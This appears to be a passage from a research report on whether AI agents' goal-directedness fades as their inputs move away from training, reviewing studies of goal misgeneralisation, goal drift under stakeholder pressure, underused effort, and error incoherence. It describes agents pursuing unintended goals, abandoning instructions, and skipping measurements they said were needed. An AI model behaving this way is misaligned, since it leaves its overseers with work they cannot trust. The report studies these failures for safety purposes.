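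The experimenters changed the grids without making them harder by reflecting them, rotating them by ninety degrees, exchanging rows with columns, or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This is good evidence that the agent doesn't favour particular directions, but it is a weak test of novelty. The grids were random, so the altered ones came from the same distribution as the originals unless the program that generated the grids favoured some direction.

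A preliminary experiment may have involved a larger shift. Arghal and colleagues showed the agent only the parts of the grid that were within three squares of it and in its line of sight. GPT-OSS-20B now retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Setting its reasoning effort to "high" didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, behaved similarly, although it wasn't observed walking into walls. Both models' written reasoning focused on the next step and took little account of past moves.

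Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models hadn't trained on similar problems and that practice in mathematics and coding didn't carry over. If so, this is a case of agents becoming less purposeful in an unfamiliar setting. But exploring a hidden grid also requires memory, which a visible map doesn't. The researchers also described the behavior without measuring how often it occurred, and they didn't vary how much of the grid was hidden, which would have been the natural way to look for a gradual decline.

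### Mistakes that lead somewhere

Some of the same agent's mistakes clearly had an aim. In one set of grids, it had to collect a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The experimenters then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It moved optimally 97.2 per cent of the time, but 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

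If only *b* had fallen, equally bad mistakes would be equally common, whether or not they led towards a key. The 75 per cent figure therefore suggests that the key attracted the agent. It is hard to say how strongly without knowing how often a random wrong move would have led towards the key. On open ground, that might be about half the time.

Another set of grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent took the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, against 75.5 per cent in identical grids with no key, even though a slightly larger share of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions didn't fully suppress this association. On that reading, training had left the agent with a weak second goal,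 and anyone who measured only its progress towards the instructed goal would have recorded a small loss of goal-directedness.

The probe described earlier suggested that many of the mistakes in ordinary grids may instead have come from a faulty picture of the grid. It correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. It located the agent and the goal less precisely as the grids grew, though its guesses were less than two squares out on average even in the largest. It did worse with walls than with the agent or the goal.

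Errors in the agent's internal map of the maze explain the smallest share of its wrong moves in the densest mazes, where it performed worst. At an obstacle density of 0.2, 88 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probe reconstructed, compared with only 37 per cent in the densest mazes. Coincidence probably accounts for part of the difference, because an open grid has more correct moves, so a mistaken move is more likely to match one.

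A second kind of probe was used to predict the agent's plans from the model's activity. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activity before the model had reasoned about its move, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activity afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For longer plans, the activity before reasoning was more informative. From it, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's activity contained some information about a route, and reasoning seemed to strengthen the information about the next move while weakening the information about later ones.

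Probes can detect information that the agent doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activations to move the agent or the goal on its supposed map, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

### Less effort within a larger task

An agent that does a task well in isolation may do it badly as part of a larger task. Everitt and colleagues tested for this in eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with their measure of how fully a model uses its abilities. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

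The models had three to five blocks and faced four kinds of task. The first was the two-block tower task described earlier. In the second, the model was given the heights in advance and had to find the best way to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also had to build those towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and 20% of the replies contained irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

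Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All eight took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. The towers it built were not the best available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

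Transcript length doesn't seem to be the main cause of these results in the three Gemini models, the only ones checked. Long transcripts can make language models less accurate even without any loss of effort, so Everitt and colleagues led the models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, at least as long as the one the full task would have needed. The models generally performed better than when they organised the same work themselves, and often about as well as on isolated subtasks. Most of the exceptions involved Gemini 1.5 Flash.

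Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement can't give a model a skill it lacks, so some of the shortfall must have been unused ability. Even with encouragement, the model didn't reach the level predicted from its performance on the subtasks.

The models may still have been pursuing goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their output short and finish promptly, and a model balancing these goals against precision will stop measuring early. Larger tasks also don't always weaken effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out their building plans as well within the full task as in isolation, despite the random errors and interruptions.

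### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures of advanced AI systems will come from the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or from "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

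Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its separate answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if the model's average answer is nearly correct but its individual answers vary.

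The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and answered questions about matters such as their own survival. In every case, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared each model's attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate on average. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions. By contrast, asking models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them but Sonnet 4, perhaps because they had more opportunity to correct themselves.

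Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell as size increased on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise.

The size effect was clearer in a synthetic experiment, in which Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. Error-incoherence also increased with each step. The networks learned only from the program's paths, so their small errors probably compounded like those of a maze agent that imitates an expert.

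### What the share of variance can't reveal

The paper drew a lot of criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". Error-incoherence is a share of a model's error and doesn't measure how large that error is, so a model that rarely fails could still have a high score, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would score 0. Critics also complained that the paper's summary emphasised cases where larger models were more incoherent, when in most of the language-model experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger.

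Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the measure is meant to describe the composition of errors, not their number. He accepted that the accompanying blog post had been careless, but maintained that the effect of task length was extremely robust, while the effect of model size was mixed. He argued that developers work hard to reduce errors but do very little to change the balance of bias and variance, so that balance might persist in more capable systems. He added that if a model pursues an unintended goal, it is safer for that goal to vary between attempts than to stay the same. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error incoherence" and call the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents.

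A small calculation done for this report shows that the measure is only loosely connected to purpose. It uses one of the paper's three versions of the decomposition. In this version, an answer is a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the error is the squared distance from the correct list. Suppose the correct answer is always A.

| The model's answers | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
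|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A half the time and B half the time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

On this question, the random guesser has an error-incoherence of 0.50 and the model that is nearly always right has one of 0.93. If a good model gradually became a random one, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.93 to 0.50. So a rise in error-incoherence isn't a straightforward sign of gradual loss of goal-directedness.

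More random mistakes don't necessarily raise variance's share of the error, and in the table they lower it. This counts against the objection that the main result is trivial because harder tasks naturally lead to more random mistakes. The objection works if the errors on easy questions are mostly systematic and those systematic errors don't multiply as the questions get harder, which is plausible but would need to be checked.

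The comparison of longer and shorter attempts at the same question is also open to criticism, because a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model's tendencies. Splitting attempts by length can't rule this out, because the experimenters didn't choose which attempts would be long.

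A more fundamental problem is that variance is measured across runs, while an agent has or lacks a goal within each run. A maze agent that picks a random corner at the start of each run and takes the shortest route there has a goal every time, even though its destinations vary. An agent that always gets stuck against the same wall shows no variance and arguably has no goal. Good strategy can even require variety, as in a game where a predictable player loses. To tell whether an agent has become aimless, we would need to check whether its moves within a run serve a common end.

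### Goals that drift over long tasks

*Goal drift* is a departure from an assigned goal during a long task. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which proposes a supervising agent to detect and correct drift, it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". If so, drift might look a lot like a gradual loss of goal-directedness. But the paper uses this description to explain why drift is hard to catch, and doesn't base it on a measurement.

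Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, did measure it, in a stock-trading simulation that Arike and colleagues had introduced the year before. The agent manages an imaginary fund, and its standing instructions tell it either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. News, market data and messages from stakeholders press it to do the opposite. At each step,

drift = ½ − ½ × (*G* − *M*) / *T*,

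where *G* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that serve the opposing one, and *T* the total budget. Drift is 0 if the whole budget serves the assigned goal and 1 if it all serves the other. An agent that bought stocks at random would score about 0.5, but so would one that carefully divided its money between the two goals, or one that invested nothing. A drift score that crept up from 0 to 0.5 would therefore be ambiguous between fading and compromise.

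The experimenters tested six models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran each simulation ten times. On this task, GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted over 30 steps under pressure, while the other five, all from 2025, showed practically no drift.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had strayed from its goal, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally strayed further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and GPT-5-mini did worse when the instructions didn't explicitly require it to use the whole budget, including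 money already in stocks.

A transcript in which an earlier agent repeatedly disobeys its instructions may well be unlike the model's training data, which would make this a distribution shift of unknown size. But the result could also be explained by the model continuing the transcript's pattern alone. A useful control would be an equally unusual transcript in which the earlier agent kept to its goal.

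In another experiment, the agent's instructions were to minimise emissions for a first phase and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten steps of the second, then a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, both GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did, and drift was generally higher across the models. This is the closest the study comes to a graded test, and it suggests that goal-directedness declines as the first phase gets longer, but it compares only two lengths.

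Most of the models that failed to recover got intermediate scores because they put their new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. The score alone could suggest that the models pursued their goal more weakly in everything they did, but the transcripts show that their purchases served the right goal.

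In another test, the experimenters let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then reversed its goal by rewriting its original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably changed course. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, while the reasoning version of Claude did much better. In almost every run, the model followed one of the two goals perfectly. The models that failed behaved like the CoinRun agent, competently pursuing a goal that no longer applied.

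It is unclear how far these patterns extend to other tasks. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to put insured patients first while under pressure from messages and deaths to treat the sickest first. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the setting.

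## Can a fading curve predict behaviour at much larger shifts?

If an agent's goal-directedness falls steadily as its inputs become less familiar, one could hope that, far enough from the training distribution, it would not pursue any goal effectively, including any wrong goal it had learned. The only remaining failures would be what Langosco and colleagues call "accidents due to incompetence". Testers could then focus on finding wrong goals close to the training distribution, where tests are easier to arrange.

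The argument assumes that goal-directedness falls steadily over the tested range, that it keeps falling beyond that range until almost none is left, and that an agent with little goal-directedness can't do much deliberate damage. Even the steady fall is in doubt. Image classifiers often drift towards a default answer, but Kang and colleagues write that they can't yet say precisely when, or how far, anyone can rely on this, and KataGo failed badly on boards that were hardly unusual. Even if an experimenter does measure a smooth decline in some agent, the argument would still need evidence that the decline continues at much larger shifts.

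### The case for expecting accidents

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will resemble industrial accidents, and they give two general reasons besides their measurements. The first is that a language model traces a path through an enormous space of possible states as it writes or acts, and only a tiny fraction of the systems that could do this behave like optimisers of a fixed goal. The second is that random errors build up along the path unless something corrects them, and an agent often can't undo what it has done in the real world.

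The rarity of optimisers proves little on its own. In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critic called the point vacuous, and Sohl-Dickstein agreed that almost every interesting property is just as rare, so developers have to work hard to achieve any of them. The critic replied that AI companies are working hard to build optimisers, because they want systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods.

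Another member of the team conceded there that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. In the same comment, the team member noted that the study hadn't examined whether a model's errors within a single transcript are correlated, as they presumably would be if they served a common goal. The experiments also varied the length and difficulty of tasks rather than their distance from the training data.

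Nor does the prediction cover agents whose training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias, the consistent part of a model's error, as follows:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

bias_mesa is the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and bias_spec is the gap between the training objective and what the developers intended. Greater capability could shrink bias_mesa and the variance towards zero, but it wouldn't shrink bias_spec, because the model would only get better at pursuing a flawed objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias_spec would then dominate the error. They believe their tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so their results can't show how agents trained on flawed objectives fail.

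### Four points and four curves

Suppose an agent scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on some measure of goal-directedness at distances *d* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 from its training distribution. The table, calculated for this report, compares four curves that come within 0.05 of every score.

| Curve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 1 − 0.1*d* | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
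| Exponential decay: exp(−0.12*d*) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Decay to a floor of 0.6: 0.6 + 0.4 exp(−0.4*d*) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Fall and recovery: 1 − 0.13*d* + 0.011*d*² | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

At distance 10, one of these curves predicts an aimless agent, another predicts a weakly goal-directed one, a third predicts an agent that has hardly changed since distance 3, and a fourth predicts one that has recovered its goal-directedness.

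More data at small distances would help less than one might expect. If each score is the share of successful episodes in a sample of 100, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.06 either way at a score of 0.9 and 0.09 at a score of 0.7, which is wider than the gaps between the curves. Reducing the margin at 0.7 to 0.01 would take about 8,000 episodes. Even perfect measurements wouldn't be enough, because adding

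0.0001 × *d*(*d* − 1)(*d* − 2)(*d* − 3)

to the straight line leaves all four points exactly where they were and raises the prediction at distance 10 from 0 to 0.5. By contrast, 100 episodes at distance 10 itself would usually be enough to tell the four curves in the table apart.

Without such a test, choosing between curves requires knowing something about why the agent's goal-directedness is fading. For example, if the agent's network reverts to moving right by default, its progress towards the cross should fall to zero where the cross could be anywhere, but level off well above zero where the cross is usually on the right.

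*Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, reports a decline that looks suitable for extrapolation. Compared with its success rate under the normal instructions, a two-armed version of π0.5 succeeded 63.6 per cent less often when the experimenters paraphrased the instructions, 72.2 per cent less often when they removed them, 87.8 per cent less often when they gave it instructions for another task, and 91.2 per cent less often when they used random English words. *Colosseum V2* describes this as performance degrading further as the language moves away from the training distribution.

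However, the order of the four conditions is based on intuition, and the distances between them are undefined. The drop with another task's instructions is also ambiguous, because a robot that followed the new instructions perfectly would fail the original task every time without becoming any less goal-directed.

Another policy in the benchmark, ACT, hardly changed under any of the four conditions. *Colosseum V2* suggests that it ignores language. If so, its curve would stay flat for any instruction, but it could not be used to predict how ACT would behave with a moved camera or an unfamiliar object.

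### How much return can a small change cost?

A mathematical result called the *simulation lemma* limits how much an agent can lose when its environment changes. It applies to *value*, the expected return when a reward *t* steps in the future counts only γ^*t* as much as an immediate one. The number γ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy,

loss of value ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γ × e_P × V_max / (1 − γ).

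Here e_R is the largest change in the expected reward for any action in any state, and V_max is the highest possible value. The remaining term, e_P, is the largest total variation distance between the old and new probabilities of the next state. (Some papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), add up the absolute differences in probability instead. That sum is twice the total variation distance, so their formula contains an extra factor of ½.)

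With γ = 0.99 and unchanged rewards, a 1 per cent change in the transition probabilities permits a loss of 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01, or 99 per cent of V_max. But Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the true worst case is milder. The usual proof adds a fresh error of e_P at every step, and after enough steps these errors add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how far the possible futures in the two environments still overlap, which is at least (1 − e_P)^*t* after *t* steps. With unchanged rewards, their result simplifies to

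largest loss / V_max = γe_P / (1 − γ + γe_P).

The table compares the two limits for γ = 0.99. Any limit above 100 per cent is uninformative, because an agent's loss can't exceed that.

| Change in transition probabilities | Limit from the usual lemma | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% of V_max | 9.0% of V_max |
| 1% | 99% | 49.7% |
| 5% | 495% | 83.2% |
| 10% | 990% | 90.8% |

Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches the worst case exactly. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while it stays in a good state. After the change, it has a probability e_P at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. Discounting at 0.99 is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance that the episode ends at each step. If e_P is also 1 per cent, the rate at which rewards stop roughly doubles, so the value roughly halves.

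The value in this example declines smoothly, though half of it disappears with the first 1 per cent of change. Applied to pairs of neighbouring environments, the lemma rules out a jump in a fixed policy's value as the transition probabilities and rewards change smoothly. But it allows a drop so steep that it would look like a jump in most practical tests. It also allows no drop at all, because it only limits how large the drop can be. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the loss as a discounted sum of the errors along the policy's path, so a change in a place the agent never visits causes no loss. Other changes may even increase the agent's return.

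Many shifts are too abrupt for the lemma's limit to be useful. If a move that always took the agent one square now always takes it two, e_P is already 1, and the limit is 99 per cent of V_max.

The lemma is also a poor foundation for the hopeful argument because it concerns a fixed policy. The agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities in each state, so all the lost value comes from how the environment responds. A smooth curve of this kind would therefore be evidence that the agent is acting as decisively as before in an environment where its policy works less well.

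### Does familiar performance predict unfamiliar performance?

A forecaster could look for patterns across many models instead of extending one agent's curve. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar and shifted data, mostly images to classify. They rescaled the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0 and 100 per cent, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. On a newly collected test set for ImageNet, the line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 models. Changing a model's size, length of training or amount of training data generally moved it along the line.

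Such a line helps predict how a new model will do on a shift that other models have already been tested on. But each shift has its own line, and each point on a line is a different model. The result therefore doesn't show how one model's accuracy changes as a shift grows, which we would need to know to extend a fading curve.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including images with added Gaussian noise and tumour recognition in tissue from different hospitals. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent on tissue from a new hospital.

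Later work found cases in which the relationship reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the models that do best on unfamiliar data may have given up some accuracy on familiar data. Selecting models by their accuracy on familiar data would then miss them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

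A *spurious correlation*, a feature that goes with the right answer in training but not elsewhere, can also bend the line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped pattern in such cases. It also examines Baek and colleagues' method of estimating accuracy on unlabelled data from how often pairs of networks agree. With a spurious correlation, agreement was higher than accuracy would suggest, presumably because the networks relied on the same misleading cue. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level is a spurious cue to the coin, so these methods seem least dependable for the shifts that expose wrong goals.

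The largest comparable study of agents used a different predictor. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 11,520 policies to reach or push a cube with a simulated robot finger. Each policy saw the scene through one of 240 separately trained networks that compressed camera images into ten numbers. The policies were trained with four cube colours and tested with other colours or with a sphere in place of the cube. Some were also tested on a real robot.

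For each compressing network, Träuble and colleagues trained a simple model to work out facts such as the cube's position from the ten numbers, then measured its errors on unfamiliar images. These errors reliably predicted how well the policies would generalise across a wide range of shifts. This is encouraging because the simple model needs about a thousandth of the computing required for even the reaching task. However, its errors were also measured on unfamiliar images, so the finding doesn't show that results at small shifts predict results at larger ones. The policies' scores also measured success at the task rather than goal-directedness.

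High scores in training may not predict how well an agent copes with unfamiliar positions, even when the body, task and reward stay the same. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) placed simulated walking robots in positions that other successful agents had reached. Agents with high returns often couldn't carry on from there. Humanoid robots had the most trouble, and the positions familiar to different agents hardly overlapped. Many agents balanced by holding the upper body in their own peculiar posture, so one agent's ordinary positions were far from anything another had seen.

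*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), the newest attempt, proposes a score that researchers can calculate from a reference dataset without running the policy. Across five policies tested on 40 real-robot tasks, the score had a correlation of 0.831 with success. But five policies are too few to settle much, since a standard 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.99.

Distance may be the wrong predictor if a model has learned the rule that governs its data. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a function with a wave-like pattern around a centre. Recovering the exact rule made it possible to determine the function's values at 56.3 per cent of the distant test points from the training data alone. Methods that measured uncertainty by distance gave those points the highest uncertainty, while groups of ordinary networks made confident but wrong predictions there. A forecast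 based on distance would be too pessimistic for an agent that had learned such a rule.

### How purpose could return

Three of the curves in the table never rise, but a real agent might become purposeful again at a large shift if a familiar cue reappeared. Distance depends on everything that has changed in the input, while a network may respond to only a few features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Apart from occasionally getting stuck, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 episodes, which excluded those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The gem was a new object, but its colour was enough to prompt purposeful behaviour.

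This result makes it plausible that goal-directed behaviour can return at larger shifts, but doesn't show it, because Langosco and colleagues didn't first find a smaller shift at which the agent wandered. An agent might wander in mazes with strange walls and nothing yellow in them, then head straight for a yellow lamp in a building that differs even more from its training mazes.

An agent might also adapt during an episode. A language-model agent can read the results of its actions, so it might work out the rules of an unfamiliar place after a confused start. *ReCoVLA* (2026) offers the closest example from robotics. When experimenters replaced familiar objects with new ones, such as a pumpkin with a tomato, a policy succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts. With a recovery system guided by a vision-language model, it succeeded in 53.3 per cent. But the recovery system was added to the policy,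 and both conditions used the same new objects. No published case seems to show an unaided policy losing its goal-directedness at one distance from the training distribution and regaining it by adapting at a greater one.

A prompt could have a similar effect on a language model. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that suitable prompts can make language models act as more goal-directed characters. This is also conjecture, but a model that had been becoming less goal-directed might start to behave purposefully if very unfamiliar material happened to contain such a prompt.

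The last possibility is that the agent remained goal-directed, but the experimenter was measuring the wrong goal. Experimenters have seen agents with unexpected goals. Besides the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues trained one to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. When they reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless. To an experimenter measuring how directly it went to the chests, the agent would seem to have become less goal-directed.

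A fading curve can also appear to recover. For example, a series of CoinRun tests could use steadily stranger scenery, with the coin halfway along the level in the moderately strange tests and back at the far end in the strangest ones. An agent that always ran to the end would score badly on getting the coin and then well again, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

### Effective but unreliable

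Even if goal-directedness eventually fell to zero, the agent would first pass through a range where it was less reliable but still effective. Sohl-Dickstein set out the ideas behind the later paper in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that he proposed a rule in which an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. Under that rule, an agent that is ten times as capable as its rivals but loses 70 per cent of its coherence still has three times their effective capability, even if the rivals lose no coherence.

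Repeated attempts can also make up for low reliability. The next table, calculated for this report, uses the earlier example of an agent that must choose correctly at ten junctions in a row, where the right exit is worth one unit more than the wrong one. It assumes that attempts are independent and that failed attempts do not harm later ones.

| *b* | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts |
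|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 4% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 35% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |

An agent with *b* = 1 looks nearly harmless in a single trial. But if it can keep trying and one success is enough to cause the harm, its goal-directedness has to fall much further before the danger goes away. Its failures might alert someone before it succeeds, so fading gives more protection where people watch the agent and can stop it.

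Developers may also remove the fading themselves. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each of a set of science questions 320 times, averaged the answers in groups, and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same. They consider this impractical for an agent's actions in the world, because usually nobody can reset the world between attempts. But an agent can consider many possible moves before making one. If the agent with *b* = 1 drew 31 independent choices at each junction and went with the majority, it would pass all ten junctions in about 97 per cent of attempts, and the vote would work equally well if its goal were wrong.

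Developers have a strong incentive to make such corrections. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay argued that less coherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but would also struggle to compete with more coherent ones in the marketplace and perhaps even in training. If that is right, the hopeful argument depends on a weakness that developers have good reason to eliminate. The argument would still hold for systematic mistakes, which voting does not remove, but those count as lost skill rather than a falling *b*.

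Moderate shifts may therefore be more dangerous than either small or large ones. Close to the training distribution, the agent is effective, but its wrong goal may rarely make it behave differently from how the intended goal would. Far away, the two goals may always conflict, but on the hopeful view the agent can do little to pursue the wrong one. If conflict rose linearly from 0 to 1 over some distance while effectiveness fell linearly from 1 to 0, their product would peak halfway. Real curves may not be linear, and the moved coin in CoinRun shows that conflict can be severe at a very small distance. Aimless behaviour can also cause serious accidents, for example in a car on a busy road.

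### What would a usable forecast need?

A forecaster would have to state the distance scale before seeing the results, and choose one that keeps increasing at large shifts, unlike the OOD score. The forecaster could then fit several curves to the results at small distances and publish their predictions for larger distances before running those tests. These held-out tests should include combinations of changes, because robot policies that tolerated two changes separately often failed when the changes were combined.

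The experimenter should score the agent at every distance against several candidate goals, including likely proxies such as a fixed direction or a usual location. With π0.5, for example, it would be easy to check whether the robot was carrying out another task when given that task's instructions. The scores should cover moves within the episode as well as the final result. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly recommend tracking performance over time while the agent acts.

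The forecast also needs error bars, and getting them on real robots takes a lot of testing. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) used more than 800 episodes and over 20 hours to test seven models, even though it ran each version of each task only once per policy. ACT succeeded in 18 per cent of runs on familiar tasks and 8 per cent of runs on unfamiliar ones. There were ten familiar and eight unfamiliar tasks, each with five versions, so ACT succeeded in about 9 of 50 familiar runs and 3 of 40 unfamiliar ones. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 9 to 31 per cent and 2 to 20 per cent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

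Those intervals cover only sampling error at tested distances. A forecast for an untested distance must also allow for the choice of curve. In the four-point example, one curve predicted a score of 0 and another predicted 0.80. If predictions from distances 0 to 3 repeatedly proved right at distance 10, for many agents and many kinds of shift, there would be some reason to trust similar predictions for a new agent at that distance, but a prediction for distance 50 would need its own tests.
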